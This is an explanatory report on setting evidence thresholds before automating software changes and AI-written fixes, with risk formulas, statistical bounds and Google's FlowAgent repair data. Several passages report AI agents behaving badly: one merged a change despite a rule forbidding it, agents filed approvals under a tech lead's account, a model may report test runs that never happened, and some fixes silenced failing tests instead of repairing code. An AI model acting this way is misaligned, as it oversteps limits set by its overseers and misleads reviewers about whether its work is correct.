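# How much evidence is needed before software changes and fixes are automated, by risk class

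## What is decided when a class of changes is automated

Organisations that write software keep their code in a shared repository and alter it one *change* at a time. A change, also called a diff or a pull request, is a self-contained edit that someone proposes and others accept or refuse. Traditionally, a second person reads each change before it is added to the repository. During 2026 several organisations stopped requiring this for some changes and let software approve them. In September GitHub announced, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that its AI reviewer could give approvals if a customer turns the option on. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library.

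Companies automate a class of changes mostly because of the volume of changes they have to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, largely because AI agents were writing code, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Organisations usually sort their changes into *change classes*, groups alike in kind and risk, and make one decision about automating each class. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, a guidance page for teams that maintain AI agents, gives a simple example. A small rewording of an agent's instructions needs only automated checks. Connecting the agent to a new tool also needs a colleague's review, and letting it act more independently needs approval from a technical lead and a business owner.

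Unlike a reviewer, who judges an existing edit, someone who automates a class of changes approves future edits on the expectation that these will resemble earlier ones.

### The path of one small fix

Suppose an online shop's account page crashes whenever a customer has left the phone number blank. A customer complains, or a monitoring program records the crash, and the fault goes onto a list of work. An engineer writes a test that reproduces the crash, edits the code until the test passes, and proposes the edit as a change. The shop's servers then run all the tests to check whether the edit has broken anything that used to work. A colleague reads the change, perhaps asks for a correction, and approves it. The change then merges, becoming part of the shared code.

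Release to users comes later, in stages. At Meta, according to Adams and colleagues, it includes a trial on a small part of the running system, called a *canary*, and then a gradual extension to the rest. Engineers watch the logs during the release. If something goes wrong, they *revert* the change, which means undoing it after the merge. A *gate* is any check that a change must pass before it goes further. The tests and the colleague's approval are gates, and so is the canary if a bad reading stops the release.

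Software can do nearly all of these steps without a person. *Automated repair* is software that finds or receives a fault, writes a fix and tests it, with or without a person approving the result. An AI agent can also do the small jobs that follow a proposed change, which Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) lists as failed checks, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's edits. Anthropic at first left approval to people. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced an AI reviewer that could comment on changes, but approving them was "still a human call". In November 2026 the company launched Claude Ship, which includes an agent that can approve a change by itself under a file of rules that the team keeps in the repository (KIberblick, *Claude Ship*, 2026). The AWS guidance makes automatic rollback the default when quality drops after release.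 People still write the rules and answer for the result.

A written rule alone does not ensure that a person performs a step. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote most of the code and a sentence in a file told them never to merge. On 24 September an agent merged a change anyway. Four days later Grazier enforced the rule through server permissions, and no agent had merged again by mid-November.

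### Three degrees of automation

Much depends on when a person reads the change, if anyone does. The mildest form of automation only suggests a fix. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a system at Google that discards candidate fixes that fail the tests and sends at most one per fault to a developer, who must approve it before it merges. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes another Google tool, which posts its fix for the developer to preview and apply. If the developer reads the suggestion, a bad one mainly wastes their time.

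At the next degree of automation, software merges the change and a person reviews it afterwards. The review can shorten the time a fault stays in the software but cannot keep it out, so this suits changes that do little harm in the hours or days before somebody looks. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* reports a 2026 framework by Hartwig Grabowski in which a person must approve changes to public contracts (the behaviour that other programs rely on) before they merge, additions can go ahead with later review, and internal, reversible tidying needs no human approval.

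The fullest degree of automation is merging changes without human review. Vercel, a web-hosting company, does this for more than half the changes to one large repository, as Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Some systems add a waiting period in which a person may object, but they still belong in this category because the change merges if nobody looks.

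Each step along this scale also removes a source of information about the changes. While people review every change, before or after the merge, their rejections and corrections provide a record of how good that class of changes is. Once they stop reviewing each one, the organisation learns about bad changes only through its remaining gates, complaints, alarms or a deliberate search.

### What makes a class risky

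Few changes contain a fault, though the measured rate varies with what a company counts. At Meta, roughly two changes in a thousand cause an outage, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026). At Amazon's video service, about 5% of the changes that reach production lead to an incident serious enough for a formal report, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026).

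Likelihood is only part of it. A fault may reach one internal tool or every customer, a property that engineers call its blast radius. It may announce itself within a minute or stay hidden for weeks. Cortex quotes an engineer whose team moved to a new major version of a software library and discovered that performance had halved only because it ran a battery of load tests lasting a week. Finally, the team may be able to undo the change completely, or only in part. A rough way to put these together is

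expected damage ≈ p × (h × t + u)

where p is the probability of a fault, h the harm per hour at the reach the change has, t the hours until the team notices and reverts it, and u the harm that remains after the revert.

Now compare two changes. One alters a single line of a billing program, so that it rounds amounts differently. The other rewrites 2,000 lines of documentation. Say that the billing line has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, would overcharge customers by $500 an hour in total, would go unnoticed for 300 hours until the monthly accounts, and would leave $20,000 of refund work. Its expected damage is 0.002 × (150,000 + 20,000), or $340. Give the documentation a 5% chance of a mistake that costs readers $1 an hour for 100 hours and leaves nothing behind, and the figure is $5. The figures are invented, but the long edit is 25 times as likely to contain a mistake and still carries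 about a seventieth of the risk. (Documentation is not always harmless. A wrong command in an installation guide can destroy data.)

Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* gives a similar pair of examples from practice. The company, which sells incident-management software, rates a 12-line change as high risk if it alters the index of a database table with 50 million rows. A 3,000-line feature can count as low risk if it has a feature flag, a switch that lets the team release it to a few users at a time and turn it off immediately. In a submission hosted by the US standards agency NIST, AWS likewise says it tests and monitors even the smallest changes to its running systems with extreme care.

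Measurements support this, with a qualification. Kurup and colleagues trained a model to identify the 149 changes that had caused incidents in a set of 2,980. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of bad changes found with the share of warnings that were right; 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.565 using only the volume of the edit, such as lines added and deleted, and 0.809 using only measures of the code itself, such as how deeply its conditions nest. Removing volume from the full model made no real difference (0.848 against 0.846). Earlier research that they cite had ranked size among the strongest predictors, and Meta's tool still warns developers about unusually long changes. Both are probably right, since a longer edit has more places to go wrong, but that affects only p, not the other terms.

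Many risk scores add their components where the formula above multiplies them, and this can hide the danger. *CCCE* (2026), a design for automatic maintenance of company code, computes

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

with weights w that sum to 1 and six components r between 0 and 1: the scope of the edit, the number of dependent projects, the involvement of business logic, gaps in the tests, past failures, and importance to the business. Suppose the weights are equal. A billing line that scores 1 for business logic and 1 for importance, and 0 elsewhere, gets 2/6. So does a long documentation edit that scores 1 for scope and 1 for having no tests. Better weights would separate them, but a low value on one component can always offset a high value on another, and none of the six measures how soon a fault would show or how easily a team could undo it. This is a good reason for flat exclusions alongside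 a score. Meta's system, for instance, treats documentation updates as a sign of safety but refuses code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on financial reporting, however low its score.

### The kinds of evidence

An organisation that wants to know whether a class is safe enough can draw on five kinds of evidence.

- Tests measure whether the code does what particular checks expect in the cases they cover. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a fix plausible if it passes a given set of tests and correct only if it meets the actual requirement. They also separate tests that were available while the fix took shape from tests held back until it was finished. If an agent writes both the fix and the test, one misunderstanding can produce both.
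- Human approvals measure whether someone with the authority to do so agreed to the change. How closely that person looked is another matter: before Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, only 16% of the company's changes received substantive comments. Nor is it certain that a person was involved. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) summarises a paper by Adam Manji, technical lead at the start-up Bashi AI, where 71 of 263 merges that required a second person's approval rested only on approvals that an agent had filed from Manji's account.
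- Reverts measure how often a team undid a change after merging it. Adams and colleagues caution that some are precautionary.
- Incidents measure harm that was large enough for someone to record. They miss regressions that engineers quietly repair, and when several changes go out close together it can be hard to tell which one was responsible. At Amazon, experts had to check by hand which change had caused which incident.
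- Audits measure how many bad changes got through without anyone noticing, because somebody goes back over a sample of accepted changes and looks for faults.

The choice among these matters because teams make decisions based on what they count. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents, as Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. That target is sensible for faults that appear quickly, but it would be a poor one for the billing line, which might not cause a revert or an incident until the end of the month.

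Automated approvals also need care, because a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the change may overlook the same mistakes. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and that model found a serious bug in 29 of them. One developer's logs cannot establish a general rate, but they suggest that two approvals from one model are worth less than two independent ones.

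### Unfamiliar changes and failures

A *track record* is the counted outcomes of earlier changes from the same class or the same source. A *routine class* has a long track record, limited possible damage and easy reversal. A *novel class* has little or no track record, or is a familiar class in conditions that its record does not cover. For example, if an agent has repaired hundreds of blank-field crashes on account pages and then starts on the payment page, those repairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Novelty is separate from risk, so *CCCE* computes both a risk score and a confidence score, which is based partly on how closely a change resembles earlier successful ones.

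A *caught failure* is a bad change that a gate stops before it can do harm. An *escaped failure* is one that passes every gate and reaches users. The distinction is slightly less clear in a staged release. A fault found while only the company's own staff have the new version counts as caught, while one found when a tenth of customers have it counts as escaped, though only to those customers. Caught failures are harder to interpret than escaped ones. Twenty caught failures in a month could mean that the gates work well, or that the source has started to produce worse changes, some of which are getting through.

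In every case, the organisation decides how much evidence it requires before changes of a class may go ahead without a person's approval. The amount and kind of evidence required is the *evidence threshold*, and it ought to be higher where a fault would spread widely, stay hidden or be hard to undo. The organisation also decides how to handle an unfamiliar change. The change may go to a person by default, or it may be approved automatically because a model trained on other kinds of change gave it a low risk score.

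A revert removes one bad change but leaves the permission in place, so the next change of the same kind merges on the same terms. *Withdrawal* returns the whole class, or everything from one source, to human approval. The case for withdrawal is clear after an escaped failure that did serious damage. It is less clear after a run of failures that the gates caught before any user was harmed, even though the incoming changes are worse than expected from the track record.

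## How many clean changes a threshold requires

An organisation can derive an evidence threshold from two costs: the cost of reviewing a change and the cost of a fault that reaches users. If nobody reviews a change, the organisation saves the reviewer's time and accepts whatever faults the reviewer would have stopped. Skipping the review pays when

Δp × C < r

where Δp is the extra probability of an escaped failure without review, C is the average cost of an escaped failure, and r is the cost of a review. The break-even failure rate is therefore r / C. Suppose a review costs $50, perhaps half an hour of an engineer's time. If an escaped failure costs $5,000, the break-even rate is 1%. If it costs $500,000, the rate is 0.01%, or one change in 10,000.

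Only the extra failures matter here, because the faults that reviewers miss reach users either way. While people still review a class, its owners can observe the extra failures directly by looking for changes that passed every automatic gate but in which the reviewer found a real fault. A clean change is one that passed the automatic gates and in which neither the reviewer nor later use revealed a fault. This is slightly stricter than the formula, since it also counts faults that the reviewer missed. The count is only as reliable as the reviewing, because a change that someone approved without reading also looks clean.

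The average cost of a failure, C, is easy to underestimate. If 99 out of 100 failures cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $11,000 and the break-even rate is about 0.45%. A team that had seen only the $1,000 failures would calculate a break-even rate of 5%, eleven times too high. Past incidents alone are therefore a poor guide to C, and the team also has to consider what the worst plausible fault in that code could do.

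### What a clean record supports

Suppose that every change in a class has the same probability p of being bad, and that the outcome of one change has no bearing on the next. The probability that n changes in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run would be unlikely if p were large, so it is evidence that p is small. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have given the observed run less than a 5% chance. The highest p that remains is the solution of

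(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The zero-failure bound is the rate of bad changes, p, at which n changes in a row would have a 5% chance of all being clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean changes support an upper bound of about 3%, and the 671 changes in Vercel's trial of merging without review would support one of about 0.45% if none of them had been bad.

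Setting the ceiling equal to the break-even rate gives the number of clean changes the threshold requires. The table assumes that a review costs $50 and uses 95% confidence.

| Cost of an escaped failure | Break-even failure rate | Changes needed, all clean | Changes needed if one is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| $500,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

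For a ceiling of 1%, one bad change raises the number of changes required from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. The number rises after the first bad change because any failure rate p above the ceiling must now be unlikely to produce either no failures or one, so n is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 with p set to the ceiling.

These numbers are small when failures are cheap but impractically large when they are expensive. A class with 1,000 changes a year would reach 299 in under four months but would take 30 years to reach 29,956. Reviewing the changes over those 30 years would cost about $1.5 million.

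The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular class has a true rate below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 299 clean changes in a row would occur at most one time in 20. An organisation that tests 40 classes whose true rate is exactly 1% should therefore expect about two of them to pass by luck.

Some organisations may reasonably require fewer clean changes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a success rate: after n successes in n trials, the expected success rate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The expected failure rate is therefore 1/(n + 2), which falls to 1% after 98 clean changes. An organisation that cared only about its average costs could stop there. The ceiling requires three times as many changes to guard against a class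 that has merely been lucky. That protection is worth more where bad changes would go unnoticed for months than where the team would see them within a day and could withdraw the permission at once.

### Failures too rare to demonstrate

For the most damaging failures, no feasible record is long enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement typical of aircraft controls, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about ten billion hours. The expected wait for one failure is more than a million years with a single copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would be very little evidence of the failure rate. Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental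 program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty in terms of prediction. Someone with no prior belief who has watched a system run without failure for some time can give only even odds that it will run for as long again without failure. Likewise, after 299 clean changes, the chance that the next 299 are all clean is about a half. This is consistent with the 1% ceiling, at which about three of the next 299 changes would be bad.

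Software companies rarely need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but the rate they do need can easily be too low to test. If a bad change to a payment system could cost $50 million, a $50 review is worth keeping until the failure rate is below one in a million. Showing that would take about three million clean, comparable changes, and hardly any organisation will make that many to its payment code.

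Reducing the cost of a failure is usually more practical than proving that failures are rarer. If a canary and an automatic revert limit the damage from a bad change to $5,000 instead of $500,000, the requirement drops from 29,956 clean changes to 299. The team then needs evidence that the canary detects the faults in question. A two-hour canary would miss a rounding error that surfaces in the monthly accounts.

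### What prior knowledge can add

A team usually knows something about a class of changes besides its record. For example, it may have analysed the code or know that the edit is mechanical. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the record. They start from a *prior*, which gives each possible failure rate a probability, and update it as outcomes arrive. When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one.

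Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic result.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many more clean tasks a cautious assessment requires. In its example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks without failing. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the program must first handle 4,602 tasks cleanly. The conservative version keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to failure rates below one in a million, above one in 10,000, and in between. It requires 46,861 clean tasks.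 After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. If the assessor's beliefs are too vague, one failure can make the claim impossible to support, however long the program then runs cleanly.

For a class whose failures do little harm, the zero-failure bound is enough without this method. The method is more useful for a class where the record alone could never meet the threshold, because the assessor has to write down the beliefs the argument relies on beyond the record, so that other people can dispute them.

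### What breaks the sums

All these calculations treat changes as independent trials, which they often are not. Suppose an agent makes 300 clean changes in ten batches, each applying the same edit to 30 files. If the changes in a batch must be either all correct or all wrong, the record contains only ten trials, and the ceiling is 26% rather than the 1% obtained by counting every change. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce seriously misplaced confidence.

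A very long clean record can be a bad sign. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two authors, describes an assessor who is 75% confident that a system's failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is at most one in 10,000. If the assessor also allows some probability that successive outcomes are linked, clean tests raise the conservative confidence at first but eventually lower it, because an unbroken run of successes may also mean that the tests were too easy or that failures went undetected. A team that has seen no failures in a class of changes would do well to check that it could have detected one.

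An average failure rate over a mixed class can hide a dangerous part of it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on how regulators might certify AI systems, simulates a system that fails 15% of the time on one kind of case and 2% on the rest. When the bad kind made up 5% of the cases, the overall failure rate was only 2.65%, and an audit of 1,600 cases certified the system 99.8% of the time. A separate guarantee for the bad kind required 312 audited cases of that kind, which means auditing about 6,240 cases if the auditor samples at random, but far fewer if the auditor deliberately samples the suspect cases. This is an argument for defining change classes narrowly, although each narrower class then needs its own 299 clean changes.

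Faults that take time to appear make a recent record look better than it is. If only half of the bad changes have shown faults by the time the team counts, 299 apparently clean changes support a ceiling of 2% on the rate of bad changes. The team can instead count only changes older than the usual delay. If a class has 100 changes a week and its faults surface within a month, the team would leave out roughly the latest 400.

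A record of clean changes also applies only to the system that produced it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists software updates and retrained models among the events that make earlier evidence uncertain. When a company replaces the model behind its coding agent, the new model may be better on average and still mishandle something the old one did well. The team can gather some evidence quickly by having the new model redo old tasks whose correct results the team already knows. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes tests of this kind for AI agents, which stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient because each trial can cost up to a dollar in model fees. Old tasks leave out whatever is new in the current work, so redoing them can reduce the number of new clean changes required but can hardly replace them.

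### Borrowing evidence for a novel class

Suppose an agent starts on a new class of changes after making 1,000 clean changes of a similar kind, with the same tests and in the same repository. Those changes seem to deserve some weight as evidence, but less than clean changes in the new class would. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a way to give partial weight to such evidence for self-driving cars. In their example, a car with a clean record in winter now drives in the same city in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because hazardous situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

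Under the conservative method, 1,000 clean winter situations counted for about as much as 120 clean summer ones. Added to 200 clean summer situations, the winter record raised confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. More winter driving would have added little, because the remaining doubt was about whether winter resembles summer.

The ratio of 1,000 to 120 depends on the beliefs in that example, so it should not be applied directly to code. The reasoning still carries over, in that a large record from a neighbouring class can replace a limited part of the evidence a novel class needs. If the ratio did hold for code, a class that needed 299 clean changes would still have to supply about 180 of its own.

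The weak point is the belief that the new class is no worse. The car's assessors had weather and traffic statistics to support it. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that software has no convincing measure of similarity, so nobody knows how much a visible difference between two products should change expectations. Modern tools can compute how similar two changes are, as *CCCE* does for its confidence score, but that would answer the objection only if someone showed that changes measured as similar also fail similarly.

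Sometimes a record from one part of the software clearly doesn't apply to another. For example, an agent's hundreds of account-page repairs don't show that it can safely change the payment page, where the code handles currencies, refunds and outside banks. The cost of a failure also differs. If an escaped failure costs $5,000 on the account page and $500,000 on the payment page, the requirement rises from 299 clean changes to 29,956. Even if all the old repairs counted, they would cover about 1% of the new requirement.

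A team can also build a record in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for new types of aircraft. Flight tests cannot show that a type will fly safely for its whole life, which may include tens of millions of flights. They only need to support the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, and those months provide evidence for the next period with a larger fleet. Similarly, for a novel class of changes, a team can require human approval at first, then merge changes automatically where only the company's own staff use the result, and then widen the release. Evidence from similar classes can reasonably shorten the early stages, but it is a weak reason to skip them.

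### What caught failures imply

The gates stop some bad changes, and the number they stop carries information about the number they miss. If the gates catch a share c of all bad changes, then

expected escapes = caught failures × (1 − c) / c

Suppose the gates catch 18 bad changes in a batch of 1,000. If their catch rate is 90%, the batch had about 20 bad changes and about two escaped. If it is 60%, the batch had about 30 and about 12 escaped. At $5,000 a failure, the break-even rate is 1%, or ten escapes in 1,000, so the class of changes qualifies for automation at a 90% catch rate but not at 60%. With 18 caught, the decision changes at a catch rate of about 64%.

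For the same reason, a rise in caught failures can mean either that the source has got worse or that the gates have improved. If the source gets worse and the number caught doubles from 18 to 36 at a 90% catch rate, the expected escapes also double, from two to four. But if 30 bad changes arrive as before and the catch rate improves from 60% to 90%, caught failures rise from 18 to 27 while escapes fall from 12 to three.

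Teams can estimate the catch rate by planting faults. They deliberately break sound changes, send them through the gates in a copy of the system that users never touch, and count how many the gates stop. If the gates stop 90 of 100 planted faults, the plausible range for the catch rate is about 83% to 94%. The 18 caught failures then imply between one and four escapes. If the gates stop all 20 of 20 planted faults, the zero-failure bound applies again, and the miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Planting faults is faster than waiting for real bad changes because the team can make as many faults as it likes.

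The planted faults have to resemble real ones, which is difficult to ensure. Obvious faults make the gates look more effective than they are. Real faults from past incidents are better, but teams usually write a new test after an incident, and that test will catch the old fault every time. The fairest sample is real faults that nobody has used to improve the gates.

Combining several gates also stops fewer bad changes than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Two gates that each stop 90% of bad changes would together stop 99% if their misses were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar assumption about separately written versions of one program. Experiments found that extra versions improved reliability much less than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Some faults are probably hard for every gate to catch. Planting faults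 and running them through all the gates together avoids this problem because it measures the combined catch rate directly.

Some of the changes a gate stops are not bad. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that makes a car brake. If the car then comes to no harm, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The paper also finds that failure records that omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Software teams can check for false alarms more easily than car makers, because they can run the stopped change in isolation and see whether it misbehaves. If six of the 18 stopped changes were false alarms, the estimated number of bad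 changes that got past the gate, at a 90% catch rate, falls from two to a little over one.

### Deciding while the record grows

Teams usually watch the record and want to decide as soon as it is good enough, rather than after a fixed number of changes. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proves that if a team checks an ordinary significance test after every step and stops at the first favourable result, the small chances of a misleading result add up.

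Restarting the count after each failure has the same effect. A class with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of producing 299 clean changes on any one attempt. If the team starts again after every bad change, the class has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Teams often justify the restart by saying they have fixed the cause. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites an older result by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

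In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald designed a sequential test for making decisions as results arrive. The team chooses a failure rate it would be happy with and one it would not accept, here 0.5% and 2%. It also chooses how often the test may mistake one rate for the other, here 5% in each direction. It then keeps a score that starts at 1 and measures how much better the 2% rate explains the record than the 0.5% rate does. The rules are as follows.

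- A clean change multiplies the score by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985.
- A bad change multiplies it by 0.02/0.005, which is 4.
- If the score reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, the team rejects the class.
- If the score falls to 1/19, the team accepts it.

With no failures, the score falls to 1/19 after 194 clean changes. One failure raises the requirement to 286 clean changes. The team rejects the class if the score rises above 19. Two failures can raise it to at most 16, which is not enough to reject the class. A third can raise it to at most 64, and each clean change before then lowers that figure. The team therefore rejects the class if 79 or fewer clean changes came before the third failure, but with 80 the score is just below 19 and the test continues.

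The test can accept a class after 194 clean changes, rather than the 299 required by the zero-failure bound, because it only has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. A class whose true rate is 1% could be either accepted or rejected. Under the zero-failure bound, 194 clean changes support a ceiling of only 1.5%. The choice of rates therefore matters as much as the arithmetic, and the break-even rate should lie between them. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* uses a more general family of scores, called *e-processes*, which remain valid whenever the team decides to stop. The reciprocal of Wald's score is one of them.

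A class's failure rate may gradually rise after the class has been accepted, and the total record is slow to show this. On a logarithmic scale, each clean change lowers Wald's score by about 0.015 and each failure raises it by about 1.39. After 10,000 clean changes, the class could have 109 failures before the score returned to its starting point. A *cumulative-sum chart* prevents this by never letting the logarithm of the score fall below zero. Three failures among fewer than 80 clean changes would then bring the score to its limit of 19, however good the earlier record. Because the chart runs indefinitely, even a class with an acceptable failure rate will eventually trigger it, so teams usually choose a higher limit than they would for a single decision.

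Monitoring of this kind detects large increases in the failure rate well but small ones poorly. *Conformance as a Distribution* simulated a different monitor on 2,000 streams of cases, each with a 2% failure rate that rose halfway through. When the rate jumped to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 cases on average. Switching to a safer fallback after the alarm cut the failures per stream from about 220 to 41. When the rate rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of the streams, after 490 cases on average.

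Escaped failures in a routine class are rarer still, so a chart of escapes alone may take years to show that a source has become worse. A chart of caught failures will usually show it sooner, because a 90% catch rate means nine caught failures for every escape. The team has to re-estimate the catch rate whenever it alters a gate, or it may think the source has become worse when the gate is just catching more failures.

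## Google's repair agents: what passing the tests shows

A team that counts clean changes needs a way to tell which changes are clean. Automated repair usually relies on a test suite, at least at first, because software can run one on every attempt without taking up anyone's time. Google has published results for two repair systems that test their own fixes. When people judged samples of those fixes, they found that many that had passed the tests were wrong. Studies in which open-source maintainers judged AI-written changes found much the same.

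Companies were repairing some faults automatically before they had large language models. In 2019 engineers at Facebook, now Meta, described two such systems. Getafix learned repair patterns from engineers' earlier fixes, and SapFix took crashes found in automatic testing and produced tested fixes, which an engineer then had to approve. Google's Passerine, the subject of a 2025 study by the company, gives a language model a bug report and lets it search the code, edit files and run tests until it has a fix. According to *Catching Developers in the Flow*, Passerine was about three times as successful with machine-reported bugs as with human-reported ones.

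### How FlowAgent produces a fix

Passerine repairs faults already in the shared code. FlowAgent, introduced in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, works on proposed changes that have failed some tests and have not yet been merged. It has to be quick, because in half of all cases the developer edits the change again within about 27 minutes of the failure. Google has run it across the company since October 2025. It works in the following steps.

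1. FlowAgent discards failures that it is unlikely to fix or that the change did not cause. It skips code that does not compile, tests that were already failing, and "flaky" tests, which can pass and fail on identical code. It also skips changes that automated tools wrote, changes that the developer has already edited again, certain file types such as images, and anything over 100 files or 1,000 lines.
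2. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google tuned on its own code reads the test logs, the description of the change and the edit itself. It then searches the code, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads the result and tries again. It must stop after 100 uses of a tool or 30 minutes.
3. Ordinary software checks that the agent ran the tests in its last round, or runs them again. This step is necessary because a language model may report a success that never happened.
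4. Another call to the model summarises the cause of the failure and the fix in a few sentences.
5. FlowAgent drops the fix if the developer has edited or submitted the change in the meantime. Otherwise it posts the fix beside the failed test, where the developer can preview and apply it.

The median time from failure to finished fix was just under ten minutes. Step 5 checks only timing, so nothing after the test run checks whether the fix is correct. An expert evaluation of FlowAgent's fixes therefore comes close to measuring how strongly a passing test run indicates that a fix is correct.

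### What the experts found

Before the launch, Google ran FlowAgent on 195 randomly chosen test failures from 37 teams. Three developers, each with at least five years' experience, judged whether each fix suited both the failure and the purpose of the change, and met to settle their disagreements. They accepted 131 of the fixes, or 67.18%. The other 64 were wrong or not exactly right. For a sample of this size, the true rate probably lies between 60% and 74%. The developers did not own the code, so they may have accepted some bad fixes or rejected some good ones.

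A failure rate of about 33% is far above any of the thresholds worked out earlier. If, as before, a review costs $50 and the reviewer would stop every wrong fix, skipping the review would pay only if a wrong fix cost less than about $150 on average. Some of the 64 were near misses that might have cost nothing, but a company could hardly count on that for every kind of code. FlowAgent avoids this risk because a developer has to apply its fix, and a colleague still reviews the change that includes it.

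### From 2.6 million failures to 28,554 applied fixes

The numbers from everyday use look much worse than the experts' verdict.

| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 | |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30% |
| FlowAgent obtained a fix | 421,818 | 54% |
| FlowAgent posted the fix | 295,508 | 70% |
| A developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22% |
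| A developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers applied a FlowAgent fix to about 1% of the changes with failing tests, and to just under 10% of the changes where the agent had posted a fix. Neither figure is a success rate. The initial filters caused the largest loss, removing 1.8 million changes before the agent tried to fix them. In addition, 126,310 fixes passed the tests but arrived after the developer had moved on.

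A fix that nobody applied may still be right. Nobody opened the posted fix on about 230,000 changes, so those cases don't show whether the fixes were good. If the share of fixes that experts judged right held for all the posted fixes, about 198,000 were right, seven times as many as developers applied.

Developers who previewed a fix had several reasons for not applying it. Some fixes were wrong, and interviews with nine developers produced examples, such as a fix that sorted a list its owner did not want sorted. But one developer, who had spent the day finding the same cause by hand, confirmed that the fix was correct. Others agreed with the diagnosis but typed a slightly different edit to suit their own style, or retyped the same edit because their editor was already open on another screen.

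Developers applied 60% of the fixes they previewed in Google's code editor and 38% of those they previewed on its review website, partly because they often looked at a fix on the website and then applied it in the editor. Since one agent produced all the fixes, the difference probably has more to do with working habits than with the quality of the fixes.

An applied fix may also be wrong. The developer may have edited it afterwards or overlooked a mistake, and Google gives no count of later reverts or incidents. The 28,554 applied fixes therefore show that developers found the tool useful, but not how often its fixes were correct. To decide whether to merge fixes without approval, somebody would have to follow a sample of the applied fixes and count the bad ones.

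### Fixes that silence the test

Some of FlowAgent's rejected fixes made a failing test pass without repairing anything. One used an "ignore" label to skip a test that checked whether the program emailed a bill, and left a note to investigate later. Another wrapped the check of a bill's total price in code that catches and discards errors, so an error there no longer made the test fail.

The problem in a third example is harder to spot. A test expected the program to send two messages, but the correct number after the developer's change was three. FlowAgent altered the test to accept any number greater than two. The altered test passes when the program sends three messages, but it would also pass if a later fault made the program send 300.

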